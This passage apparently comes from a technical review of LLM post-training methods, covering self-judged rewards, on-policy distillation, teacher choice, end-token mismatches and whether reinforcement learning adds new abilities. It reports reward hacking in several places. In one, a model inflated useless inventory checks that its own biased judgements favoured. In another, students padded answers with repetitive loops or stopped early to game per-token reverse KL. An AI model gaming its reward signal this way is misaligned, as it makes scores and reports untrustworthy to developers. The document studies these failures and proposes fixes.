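All of this depends on the model's judgement, and a model that often makes mistakes may also misjudge them. Yao and colleagues labelled 764 actions by hand in a text game about cooking a meal, then asked several models whether each action had been useful. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model agreed with the human labels 67% of the time, compared with 85% for GPT-4o.

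The model's errors were systematic, which is worse than random noise. It judged inventory checks favourably 81% of the time, although they rarely help. When the team trained the model using these judgements as rewards, inventory checks rose from 9% to 24% of its actions. This was a form of reward hacking, in which the model learned to exploit the bias in its own judgements.

Yao and colleagues' remedy, called MISE, also rewards the model for judging itself realistically. Let $p_{\text{self}}$ be the share of its actions that the model approved of, and $p_{\text{real}}$ the share of the task it completed. The calibration reward is

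$$r_C = 2\,\text{clip}\big(1.2-2\,|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{self}}|,\;0,\;1\big)-1$$

A model that approves of 60% of its actions but completes only 20% of the task gets −0.2. If the two shares differ by no more than 0.1, it gets the full reward of +1. This is a crude check, because a good attempt can include many useless actions, but it makes blanket self-approval costly. Inventory checks fell to 14% of actions, and the success rate rose:

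| Training of the Llama 3 model | Accuracy of its judgements | Success on new games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 17.2% |
| PPO | 68.1% | 24.5% |
| PPO with random judgements as rewards | 64.2% | 19.0% |
| PPO with its own judgements as rewards | 65.9% | 25.6% |
| MISE (its own judgements, with calibration) | 72.3% | 28.9% |

A model that judges two-thirds of actions correctly can provide a useful reward, but without calibration the gain over PPO was only about one point.

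Giving the judge more information helps, but it can leak the answer. Suppose a student is halfway through a calculation whose result is 117. The teacher copy has seen the solution, so it might give "117" a probability of 90% at a point where the student gives it 1%. The token's advantage would be $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$, which strongly pushes the student to state the result without working it out. On a new problem, the student would have no solution to copy from and would be guessing.

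OPSD limits this danger by training only on the first 1,024 tokens of an attempt, where a final answer is less likely to appear. Its gains on separate competition problems also suggest that the students learned more than answers. But a teacher that has the solution has little need to express doubt or check its work, and the student may copy that confidence. This subtler leak is harder to rule out. Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues in which self-distillation weakened reasoning by suppressing expressions of uncertainty. The shorter answers after SDPO could therefore be a warning sign on problems where checking matters, even though scores rose in Hübotter and colleagues' tests.

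Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* that, on a wrong attempt, the teacher may still favour tokens that look sensible in the short run. Their method combines GRPO with self-distillation, but it uses the teacher's scores only on attempts the verifier accepted and gradually reduces the teacher's weight. With Qwen3-4B and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, the better version of the method scored 38.0% on AIME 2024 and 32.7% on AIME 2025 after 400 steps, compared with 28.0% and 24.2% for GRPO.

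This safeguard removes one of the main attractions of self-distillation, the ability to learn from problems on which every attempt fails. Even this result depended on a stronger model, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the worked solutions given to the teacher copy.

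## Whether a stronger teacher makes a better student

In distillation, weaker teachers have sometimes trained students as well as stronger ones or better, even though a stronger model writes better solutions for the student to copy and should be a better judge of the student's own attempts. Guha and colleagues improved their 7-billion-parameter students partly by switching from DeepSeek-R1 to the much smaller QwQ-32B, and other teams have found that students got worse when trained by teachers that outscored them.

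### Small students and long solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems, changing only who wrote the solutions. In one comparison, a reasoning model (QwQ-32B-Preview) wrote long solutions with a lot of reflection, and an ordinary model of the same size wrote short ones. In the other, the teachers were ordinary models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. These are average scores over five mathematics tests for seven of the students:

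| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

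All five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer learned more from short solutions, and all five larger ones learned more from long solutions. The team calls this the small model learnability gap.

The evidence about teacher strength is more limited. Only the three smallest students scored higher with the weaker teacher, by 3.5, 1.9 and 0.8 points. Each student attempted each problem once, so solving one more AIME problem raises its average by 0.7 points, and the 0.8-point margin could be luck. The largest students scored higher with the stronger teacher, but the comparison was lopsided because the weaker teacher, a 3B model, was smaller than those students.

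A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, so size may not be the cause. The team suspects that small students lack the knowledge to follow a long solution. Fine-tuning mostly changed the probabilities of words such as "wait" and "But". A student could easily copy these expressions of doubt without being able to find mistakes.

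Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 when trained on a mix of one-fifth long solutions and four-fifths short ones, better than when trained on either kind alone.

Later small models show that the gap isn't a fixed limit. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model and OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B learned to write long solutions and scored about 29% and 59% on AIME 2024, while no 3B student in the 2025 study's main comparison got above 10%. DeepSeek used about 100 times as many examples as the study did and started from a mathematics model. These successes don't show that short solutions would have done worse with the same amount of data, but they suggest that the warning applies mainly to general-purpose students under about 3 billion parameters and to small datasets.

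### A stronger teacher that taught nothing

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, from April 2026, Li and colleagues (a different team) found that a strong teacher can also fail in on-policy distillation, even though the student writes the text and never has to copy a solution that is too hard for it.

Their student was DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. One teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after a long run of reinforcement learning. The other was DeepSeek's distilled 7B model, which scored slightly higher than JustRL. The team measured how much of the distance to the teacher each student covered:

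$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{score after}-\text{score before}}{\text{teacher's score}-\text{score before}}$$

The student recovered more than 80% of the gap with JustRL as the teacher but didn't improve with the 7B teacher. Similarly, one size up, a distilled 7B student learned from a 7B model trained further with reinforcement learning but gained little from DeepSeek's distilled 14B model.

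The team then reversed the experiment and made JustRL the student. When the teacher was an earlier version of JustRL, the student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. This was expected, since the method moves the student towards the teacher whether or not the teacher is better. Surprisingly, JustRL fell to the same level, along an almost identical path, when the teacher was the 7B model, which had outscored it.

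DeepSeek trained its distilled 1.5B and 7B models on the same 800,000 examples. Both apparently learned the same way of solving problems, which the 7B model carries out more accurately. If so, they assign similar probabilities to the tokens in a small model's attempt, and using the larger one as the grader makes little difference. JustRL had learned habits that work better for a 1.5B model, and training with either teacher would remove them.

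### Overlap and new knowledge

To see what distinguishes a good match, Li and colleagues compared the 16 most probable tokens of each model at every position in the student's attempts:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{number of tokens on both lists}}{16}$$

In the successful run with JustRL, the average overlap rose from about 72% (11 to 12 shared tokens) to 91% (14 to 15). In the failed run with the 7B teacher, it hardly changed.

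Li and colleagues propose two conditions for success. First, the two models must have compatible reasoning patterns, which show up as high overlap at the start of training. They tested this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and two 4-billion-parameter teachers of about equal ability. One teacher was an ordinary post-trained Qwen3-4B, and the other was Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning. The second teacher, which like the student had never been through ordinary post-training, started with more overlap and produced the better student. Overlap with the first teacher eventually reached the same level, but that student's scores remained lower.

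The other condition is that the teacher has capabilities the student hasn't already learned from its own training. In both the DeepSeek and Qwen families, a larger model trained by the same process as the student was a poor teacher until it received further reinforcement learning.

Developers can measure overlap before they start, but "new knowledge" is harder to measure. Alibaba's 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student had already trained on its teachers' written answers, yet it gained another 19 points on AIME 2024 when a teacher graded its attempts, so it had evidently not learned everything in the text it had seen. In practice, the new-knowledge condition means preferring a teacher with extra reinforcement learning over one that is merely larger.

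It's also unclear why the 7B teacher failed, since its scores did contain useful information. Given a random correct attempt and a random wrong one, it gives the correct one the higher average score 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL, the successful teacher. The team suggests that the 7B teacher's scores for individual tokens pull the student's parameters in conflicting directions and partly cancel out, but it didn't test this.

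### Did a second study find the opposite?

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) also used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, but the most capable of its four teachers, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with GRPO, did badly. A teacher fitting the same description had been the successful one in the April paper.

The April teacher came from Qwen3-4B-Base, while the July teacher came from the post-trained Qwen3-4B, whose behavior is further from a base model's. Both results therefore fit the idea that a student needs a compatible teacher.

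The July failure was also milder than the paper's text suggests. The text puts the student's AIME 2025 score near 2% throughout training, but the results table gives 9.4% to 13.5%, depending on the version of the method. Averaged over seven tests, the student reached 26.7% with the 4B teacher and 28.1% with a 1.7B teacher that had also been through GRPO. Reinforcement learning without a teacher brought the same student to 22.4%. The stronger teacher therefore helped, but the student did no better with it than with the weaker one, even though the 4B teacher scored 65.4% on the same tests and the 1.7B teacher scored 50.2%.

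When the student was a post-trained Qwen3-1.7B, the order changed, and the 4B teacher gave better results on three of four competitions. Most of its advantage came from AIME 2025, where the student scored 37.5% instead of 32.5%. A student that starts closer to the teacher can benefit more from the teacher's strength.

The studies disagree about how to predict failure. Wang and colleagues subtract the teacher's average score for wrong attempts from its average score for correct ones. They found that this difference tracked how well each teacher worked, and it was negative for the 4B teacher, which on average scored the student's wrong attempts higher. In the April study, the failed 7B teacher scored correct attempts higher just as reliably as the successful one. Both findings can be right if scoring correct attempts higher is necessary for a teacher to work but not sufficient. In that case,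 a developer could use this test to rule out a teacher but not to choose one.

### How grading weakens on long attempts

A compatible teacher can still become less helpful as the student's attempt gets longer. The student makes choices the teacher wouldn't have made, and after thousands of tokens the teacher is scoring text unlike anything it would generate.

The April team measured this by having the student attempt 2,000 problems and keeping only the attempts that ran past 16,000 tokens. They cut each attempt off at several points and let the teacher finish it. The teacher's success rate was 37 percentage points above the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, and 2 points above when it took over after 16,000.

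The size of this drop probably doesn't apply to ordinary attempts. Attempts that run past 16,000 tokens are likely to include many in which the student was hopelessly stuck, and finishing an attempt is a different task from grading one. But long attempts also caused problems in the team's training runs. Students did best when training cut their attempts off at 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. At 500 and 1,000 tokens, they had too little text to learn from. At 10,000 and 15,000, training went well at first and then collapsed. In the 15,000-token run, the student's choices first became erratic at the end of its attempts, then progressively earlier as training continued.

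### Can a student game reverse KL?

Several teams have seen students write longer and longer answers, often full of repetition, while the measured disagreement with the teacher shrank. This seems to conflict with Thinking Machines' description of reverse KL as "unhackable", which they gave because a student can only reach zero by behaving like the teacher.

*Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) shows how this can happen. In one run, the share of attempts containing a repetitive loop rose from 17% to 48%. In one case, the student wrote "I hope it is correct" 149 times. The teacher's scores do almost nothing to stop a loop once it has started. When the researchers varied the number of repetitions in loops taken from the student's attempts, the KL between the two models was 63 times lower after 16 repetitions than at the start. The teacher had also become more certain of what came next, and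 when it continued the student's loops itself, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

This is consistent with the mathematical claim. The reverse KL between complete answers is the sum of the values at each position, which are never negative, so adding text can't reduce the total, but it can reduce the average per token. Suppose a 500-token answer has a total KL of 50, or 0.1 per token. If the student adds 4,500 repetitive tokens with a KL of 0.0004 each, the total rises to 51.8 but the average falls to about 0.01.

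Training software often averages the score over tokens, and Wang and colleagues argue that students exploit this by either padding a bad attempt, which dilutes its penalties, or writing a safe opening, such as a restatement of the problem, and stopping before the teacher penalizes anything. The researchers observed both very long and very short answers, and accuracy fell as the average score rose.

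Their explanation is only partly convincing. In the usual version of the method, each token's update depends on its own score, so a padding token gets no credit for diluting earlier penalties. Dilution weakens the correction of the mistakes but doesn't directly teach the student to pad.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, identify a more definite flaw. The exact reverse KL for a complete answer charges each token for the disagreement that follows it. Stopping has no such cost, because nothing follows. The usual method ignores later disagreement, so continuing looks cheaper than it is. If $p$ is the student's probability of stopping at some point, and $C$ is the disagreement it can expect in the text after that point, the missing push towards stopping is

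$$\Delta_{\text{exact}}-\Delta_{\text{usual}}=p\,C\ge 0$$

where each $\Delta$ is the average change in the raw score for stopping, per unit of learning rate. With $p=0.2$ and $C=5$, the method leaves out a push of 1. As the student approaches the teacher, $C$ shrinks and the flaw disappears. It may therefore explain why answers often grow early in training and then get shorter, but it is a poor explanation for growth that never stops.

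The word "unhackable" therefore doesn't describe the simplified version that most developers use.

### Two ways to end an answer

Some of the worst cases of runaway length had a much simpler cause involving end tokens, the special tokens a model produces to end its answer. Many models have more than one. Qwen3 base models use a token that marks the end of a document, while post-trained Qwen3 models mostly use one that marks the end of a conversational turn.

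On-policy distillation treats the two models' end tokens as unrelated. Suppose the student has finished an attempt and gives its own end token a probability of 80%. The teacher is also likely to stop, but it gives the student's end token 0.1% and its own 85%. The student's token then gets a score of $\ln(0.001/0.8)\approx-6.7$, a heavy penalty for stopping at the right moment. The student can't switch to the teacher's token either, because it almost never samples it. Yang and colleagues measured the probability at about $10^{-11}$. In their run, the student's probability of stopping at the end of an attempt fell from roughly 80% to almost zero.

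Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, tested how much of the damage came from this mismatch. They taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-8B for 200 steps:

| Treatment of end tokens | Attempts that hit the length limit | Average answer length in testing | Teacher's probability on shared top tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left mismatched | 95% | 7,234 tokens | 98.8% |
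| Treated as the same token | 25% | 3,939 tokens | 98.9% |
| Ignored in the update | 25% | 3,761 tokens | about 99% |

Either repair was enough to remove the collapse. Tracking overlap, a common measure of agreement, would not have revealed the problem, because overlap was practically the same in the broken run and the repaired ones (last column). Developers who track overlap also need to track how many attempts finish.

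The team also created a mismatch artificially by making the teacher appear to reject an ordinary token such as "The" or "So". The student stopped using the token, and its accuracy fell only slightly. A mismatch does serious harm when the student can't do without the token and can't learn the teacher's alternative.

Telling the software to stop at either token doesn't help, because the student is still penalised for using its own. Yang and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the end tokens and treat the total as the probability of stopping. In the example above, this changes the student's score to $\ln(0.851/0.8)\approx+0.06$. The method greatly reduced runaway length with Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The Gemma student and teacher had the same end tokens in their settings but had learned to use different ones, so comparing the settings would not have revealed the problem.

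A student that keeps writing until it hits the length limit may still be able to solve the problem. In some of the team's examples, the student reached the correct answer early and then kept writing. How much this lowered its test score depended on how the grading program located the answer.

### What the repair doesn't explain

Mismatched end tokens can't explain every collapse. JustRL-1.5B was made by training the April study's student with reinforcement learning, so the two almost certainly ended their answers in the same way, yet training still collapsed with attempts of 10,000 tokens or more. Wang and colleagues also saw answers grow to the length limit when both the student and the teacher had been through Qwen3's post-training.

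The clearest case is K2-Horizon, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released copies from several stages of training. Yang and colleagues used the final version to teach the earliest one for 400 steps, treating their end tokens as the same token. The student's answers grew longer, levelled off, and then grew again until almost every attempt hit the length limit, and the team doesn't know why.

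Loops may contribute to such cases, since the teacher's scores don't help the student stop repeating itself. Mismatched end tokens could have started the rise in looping that Yu and colleagues measured, but their test with added repetitions doesn't depend on how a loop began.

### Remedies

The first thing to check is whether the student and teacher end their answers with the same token, because the repair costs almost nothing.

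If the models differ more broadly, a cold start, which means first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text, brings them closer. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 solutions by its 4B teacher before on-policy distillation. The student then started with a much higher overlap with the teacher and stayed ahead of one that skipped this stage. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the first student also got far more training. But Zhang and colleagues give a good reason to fine-tune first. Fine-tuning on the teacher's text raises the probability of tokens that the student almost never writes, while on-policy distillation barely changes it.

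Scoring more of the teacher's probabilities doesn't solve this. When Zhang and colleagues used the top 16 tokens at each position with reverse KL, the share of attempts that hit the limit still rose from 14% to 100%.

Even after a cold start, some students learn more from a teacher than others. The same team fine-tuned three base models on 400,000 solutions and then had Qwen3-8B grade their attempts. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the average score of the 8B student, which was the same size as the teacher, by 5.1 points. It raised the 4B student's average by 3.8 points and the 1.7B student's by only 0.8.

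Presenting problems as the teacher saw them in training also helps. In the April study, changing only the wording of the prompts to match JustRL's training prompts let the student recover about 85% of the gap, up from about 80%. Using the teacher's training problems helped too but made the student's output less varied, so the team recommends mixing in other problems.

Shorter attempts avoid the text on which the teacher is least reliable, and they save a great deal of computation. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, repeated the successful pairing of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model with JustRL. They also paired OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B with the version that JustRL's developers had trained from it. The full length limit was 15,360 tokens, and the scores are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, an easier competition:

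| Part of the attempt used | DeepSeek student | Training time | OpenMath student | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 54.8% | 29.7 hours | 73.0% | 39.6 hours |
| First 25% | 55.0% | 10.2 hours | 73.9% | 10.4 hours |
| First 10% | 53.3% | 5.3 hours | 74.1% | 5.2 hours |
| Short at first, then longer | 55.1% | 10.1 hours | 73.5% | 10.0 hours |

Training on the first quarter of the attempt worked as well as training on all of it and took about a third of the time or less. When the team trained on one segment at a time, the later segments helped least, and some made the student worse.

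Training on only the start of each attempt can fail for agents. In a simulated navigation task, the student had to get around an obstacle before reaching its target. Training on full attempts succeeded every time, but training on the first 10% or 20% never did, because those parts ended before the manoeuvre the student needed to learn. Starting with a short part of each attempt and gradually lengthening it worked in both settings, so it is safer for tasks whose later stages require different skills.

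The same study explains why developers don't restore the term that the usual method leaves out. Counting all later disagreement with the teacher against each token also adds the errors in the teacher's later scores to that token's total. If the typical error grows in proportion to the position in the text, the mean squared error in the first token's total grows with the cube of the attempt's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by about eight.

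The remaining remedies change how much individual tokens count. Yu and colleagues found that the most negative 1% of scores supplied nearly half of the gradient. Wang and colleagues tried cutting scores off at fixed limits, and also compressing them with a logarithm. Yu and colleagues use an exponential curve that never goes below −2:

| Original score $A$ | Logarithm: $-\ln(1+\lvert A\rvert)$ | Exponential: $2(e^{A/2}-1)$ |
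|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| −2.3 | −1.19 | −1.37 |
| −22.5 | −3.16 | −2.00 |

The logarithm hardly changes small scores but greatly reduces extreme ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it worked best with the compatible 1.7B teacher, raising the student's average from 28.1% to 30.4%. With the less compatible 4B teacher, it made almost no difference, and fixed limits worked better, raising the average from 26.7% to 28.1%.

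Limiting penalties doesn't help the student find tokens it never samples. For those tokens, Zhang and colleagues switch to forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens, because forward KL can raise the probability of a token the student has never sampled. Yu and colleagues combine a similar correction with their limit on penalties, and ignore positions where the student and teacher already agree. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, ordinary on-policy distillation gave an average score of 6.9%. Training on the 60% of positions with the closest agreement gave 7.2%, training on the 20% with the most disagreement gave 14.6%, and the full method gave about 20%.

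This can be reconciled with the April finding that training on shared tokens is enough. Two models can both list a token but assign it very different probabilities. The April method still trains the student on these differences, whereas a rule that keeps only closely matched positions discards most of them. The April student also started with a much more compatible teacher.

Some of the gains from these methods may come from fixing the length problem indirectly. Yu and colleagues' baseline had clearly gone wrong, since its answers averaged more than 22,000 tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' main test with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, switching to forward KL where needed raised the average score on four competitions from 15.8% to 18.1%. A separate run with the same student and teacher scored 18.5% on those competitions by treating the two end tokens as one, without any forward KL. After a cold start that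 taught students the teacher's format, switching selectively to forward KL still added between 1.4 and 2.1 points and lengthened each training step by at most 7%.

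## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, and how the methods are combined

A verifier can reward only the attempts a model makes itself, so some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. If they are right, a small model needs a teacher to gain new abilities, and reinforcement learning is mainly useful afterward, to make those abilities more reliable.

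### More reliable or more capable

Pass@1 can't settle the question, because it rises in both cases. Pass@k with a large k comes closer, since it counts every problem the model solves even rarely. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes a model's success rates like this:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
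| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average is almost three times the untrained model's. But with seven or more attempts, the untrained model has the higher average because it still solves problem B occasionally.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in almost all their experiments. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by GRPO. The six tests ranged from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. They saw the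 same reversal in programming and in problems with images.

They also followed one model through training. Its pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 steadily fell. Loss of variety explains part of the fall, but when the team raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. The choice of algorithm made little difference, as all six tested, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, left pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

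By contrast, DeepSeek's distilled 7B model beat its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts Yue and colleagues tested. They conclude that distillation can give a model new ways of reasoning, while current reinforcement learning stays within what the base model can already do.

That conclusion needs some qualification because the distilled model learned from solutions generated by a much larger model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. The solutions were new to the student, but the teacher's base model may already have been able to produce them.

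### How pass@k can reward guessing

A verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses, which become more likely with more attempts. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so the chance of at least one correct guess is 12% in 128 attempts and 64% in 1,024. Models guess better than that, since partly correct reasoning narrows the choice. If a faulty attempt reaches the right answer 1% of the time, at least one of 128 such attempts will be right 72% of the time.

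This favours whichever model gives more varied answers, usually the untrained one, because a trained model that gives the same wrong answer 128 times gains nothing from the extra attempts.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems each model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had done so on five out of six, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model on four out of six. Most of the rare successes therefore came from correct reasoning, though a difference of one AIME problem is too small to show which model can solve more.

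The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems. This is stronger evidence, because a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

### Longer training and more detailed rewards

One objection is that the runs were too short. NVIDIA's ProRL team trained a 1.5B model for thousands of steps and argues that long training on varied problems does expand what a model can solve. But the model's largest gain, on logic puzzles, was in average score, which doesn't show that the starting model would have failed the same puzzles even with hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change their result.

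*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports a middle position. Short training mostly taught the models in that study to set out and format their answers, while longer training modestly improved their reasoning. The study also examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token) but got right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when it sampled 64 attempts at each. This is a weak test of the limits of reinforcement learning, because the untrained model already solved these problems in 23.5% of single attempts on average.

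Clay and colleagues argue that the limit comes from pass-or-fail rewards, not from reinforcement learning as such. Their main evidence is the AIME problem on which credit for intermediate steps raised a 7B model's success rate from 4% to 92%. Some of the model's solutions combined steps differently from the reference solution. However, a model with a 4% success rate has a more than 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 attempts, so the base model could already solve this one by the pass@k standard.

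In a harder case from the same study, the team trained one copy of the model to avoid the correct answer before reinforcement learning, which reduced its success rate to zero. When rewarded for intermediate steps, that copy learned to complete many of them, but it never reached the right answer in 128 test attempts. Rewarding intermediate steps had made a rare success common in the earlier case, but it didn't restore the success this copy had lost.

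Reinforcement learning can help a model solve new problems even with pass-or-fail rewards. By practising easier problems, the model may get better at a technique that harder ones also need, and so start to solve some on which every earlier attempt failed. Pass@k measures only roughly how often this happens, because a problem that a model solves once in 10,000 attempts will usually look unsolvable after 256. If training raises the success rate on such a problem to 50%, the model could in some sense already solve it, but the ability is new for anyone using the model.

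The evidence up to 2026 therefore supports a limited version of Yue and colleagues' claim. Ordinary reinforcement learning runs on small models mostly raise the success rate on problems the models could already sometimes solve, and the models often stop solving some problems they rarely solved before. The higher success rate is still useful to someone who asks only once.

### Random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly brings out what a model already knows, the reward may matter less than one would expect. In a 2025 study described by Clay and colleagues, Shao and colleagues trained models with random or incorrect rewards. Qwen models still improved at mathematics, but other model families did not show the same gains. Among other changes, Qwen2.5-Math began to reason in code more often.

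On average, a random reward should have no effect, because a reward unrelated to the attempt acts like a baseline and its contribution to the policy gradient averages out to zero. Clay and colleagues suggest that a model's most common answers are rewarded most often simply because the model gives them most often. But random rewards penalise those answers as often as they reward them, so something else must favour common answers. Clipping is a plausible cause, since it lets the probability of common tokens rise further than that of rare ones.

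Clay and colleagues then tested when the effect occurs, giving each attempt a random reward between 0 and 1:

| Model | Training prompts | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 mathematics problems | Better at mathematics |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 varied chat requests | Little change on MATH, worse on AMC |
| OLMo 3, after fine-tuning | 100 mathematics problems | GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%; other skills mostly intact |
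| OLMo 3, after fine-tuning | 10,000 mixed prompts | All tested skills collapsed |

Random rewards on a narrow set of problems seem to strengthen the model's existing tendencies. These tendencies are good in Qwen's mathematics model, but the same training did great damage to OLMo 3.

A gain on a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the verifier's judgements. Researchers can check by repeating the run with random rewards or on a second model family. The problem is widespread because much of the work on small models uses Qwen, and DeepSeek's most used distilled models are built on it. It matters more when a study compares reinforcement learning with distillation than when it compares two versions of reinforcement learning on the same model, since both versions can benefit from the effect.

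### Why studies disagree about which method wins

Two studies from 2026 compared GRPO with on-policy distillation on the same starting models and the same problems, and got different winners. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Distillation*, used a teacher with 30 billion parameters and averaged scores over six mathematics competitions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, used an 8-billion-parameter teacher and ten mathematics tests, some of them much easier. Scores are comparable only within a row:

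| Study | Student | Before training | GRPO | On-policy distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 13.4% | 24.5% | 31.1% | 65.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 52.4% | 57.3% | 53.1% | 65.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.9% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 59.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 46.3% | 57.4% | 56.0% | 59.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B | 31.7% | 36.9% | 35.3% | 59.0% |

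The size of the teacher's lead over the student explains much of this. Distillation won clearly only where the teacher started more than 50 points ahead. Where the lead was about 13 points, the student had less to learn from the teacher and already solved enough problems for GRPO to work well. The teacher was also far ahead in DeepSeek's 32B comparison, which distillation won easily. The last row is an exception, since GRPO won even though the teacher was 27 points ahead. The student and teacher in that row came from different model families, and distillation from a stronger teacher often fails when its style of reasoning doesn't match the student's.

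Short experiments favour distillation. In both studies, distillation improved the student quickly and then levelled off or declined, while GRPO improved it slowly but for longer. Comparing the methods over the same number of attempts, rather than the same number of hours, also favours distillation. Chen and colleagues gave both methods 200 updates with the same number of attempts, but for the 1.7B student GRPO took 5.1 hours and distillation took 14.3. In equal time, GRPO could have made almost three times as many updates.

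Both methods improved performance on a subject outside the training data. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics, yet its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 44.5% to 52.8% with GRPO and to 53.1% with distillation. On this evidence, neither method generalises better.

### Distillation first, then reinforcement learning

Distillation and reinforcement learning have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use them in sequence. Distillation can teach a student to solve tasks it almost always fails. Once the student sometimes succeeds, reinforcement learning can reward the verified successes. In early work, *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) found that this helps even a very small model. Reinforcement learning improved an already distilled Qwen2.5-1.5B to 39.3% on AIME 2024.

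Ye, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OPDSearch+*, tested the sequence on a model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The student was Qwen2.5-3B, a base model, and the teacher was an ordinary instruction-tuned model with 14 billion parameters and no special training in search. Training had two stages:

1. The student wrote eight attempts at each question, with up to four rounds of searching, and learned from the teacher by on-policy distillation, with no reward for correct answers. Text returned by the search engine didn't count.
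2. The team took the best version from this stage and trained it with GRPO, without the teacher. An exactly correct answer earned 0.9 of the reward, and correct formatting earned the other 0.1.

The first stage used an estimate of forward KL that weighted each token by the teacher's probability divided by the student's, capped at 10. If the student assigned a good search term a probability of 2% and the teacher assigned it 60%, the ratio would be 30, but the weight would be 10. The cap keeps a few tokens from dominating the update. Two alternative losses failed within about 20 steps under the same settings, though they might have worked under others.

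The team also ran each stage alone, both at once, and a version that began with fine-tuning on the teacher's correct attempts. These are the shares of exactly correct answers, averaged over three sets of questions that usually need one search and four that need several:

| Training of the 3B student | One search | Several searches | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 51.4% | 23.1% | 35.2% |
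| Fine-tuning only | 41.6% | 25.6% | 32.6% |
| On-policy distillation only | 44.3% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Distillation and reinforcement learning at once | 44.4% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 35.4% | 41.9% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 52.0% | 38.1% | 44.0% |
| The 14B teacher, untrained | 46.8% | 34.7% | 39.9% |

On questions that need one search, reinforcement learning alone did almost as well as the full sequence, because the student could find correct answers by itself. On questions that need several searches, it scored 15 points lower than the full sequence. The student has to split such a question into parts and search for each, a strategy it would rarely find by chance. It learned this strategy from the teacher through distillation, and reinforcement learning then improved its answers until it outscored the teacher.

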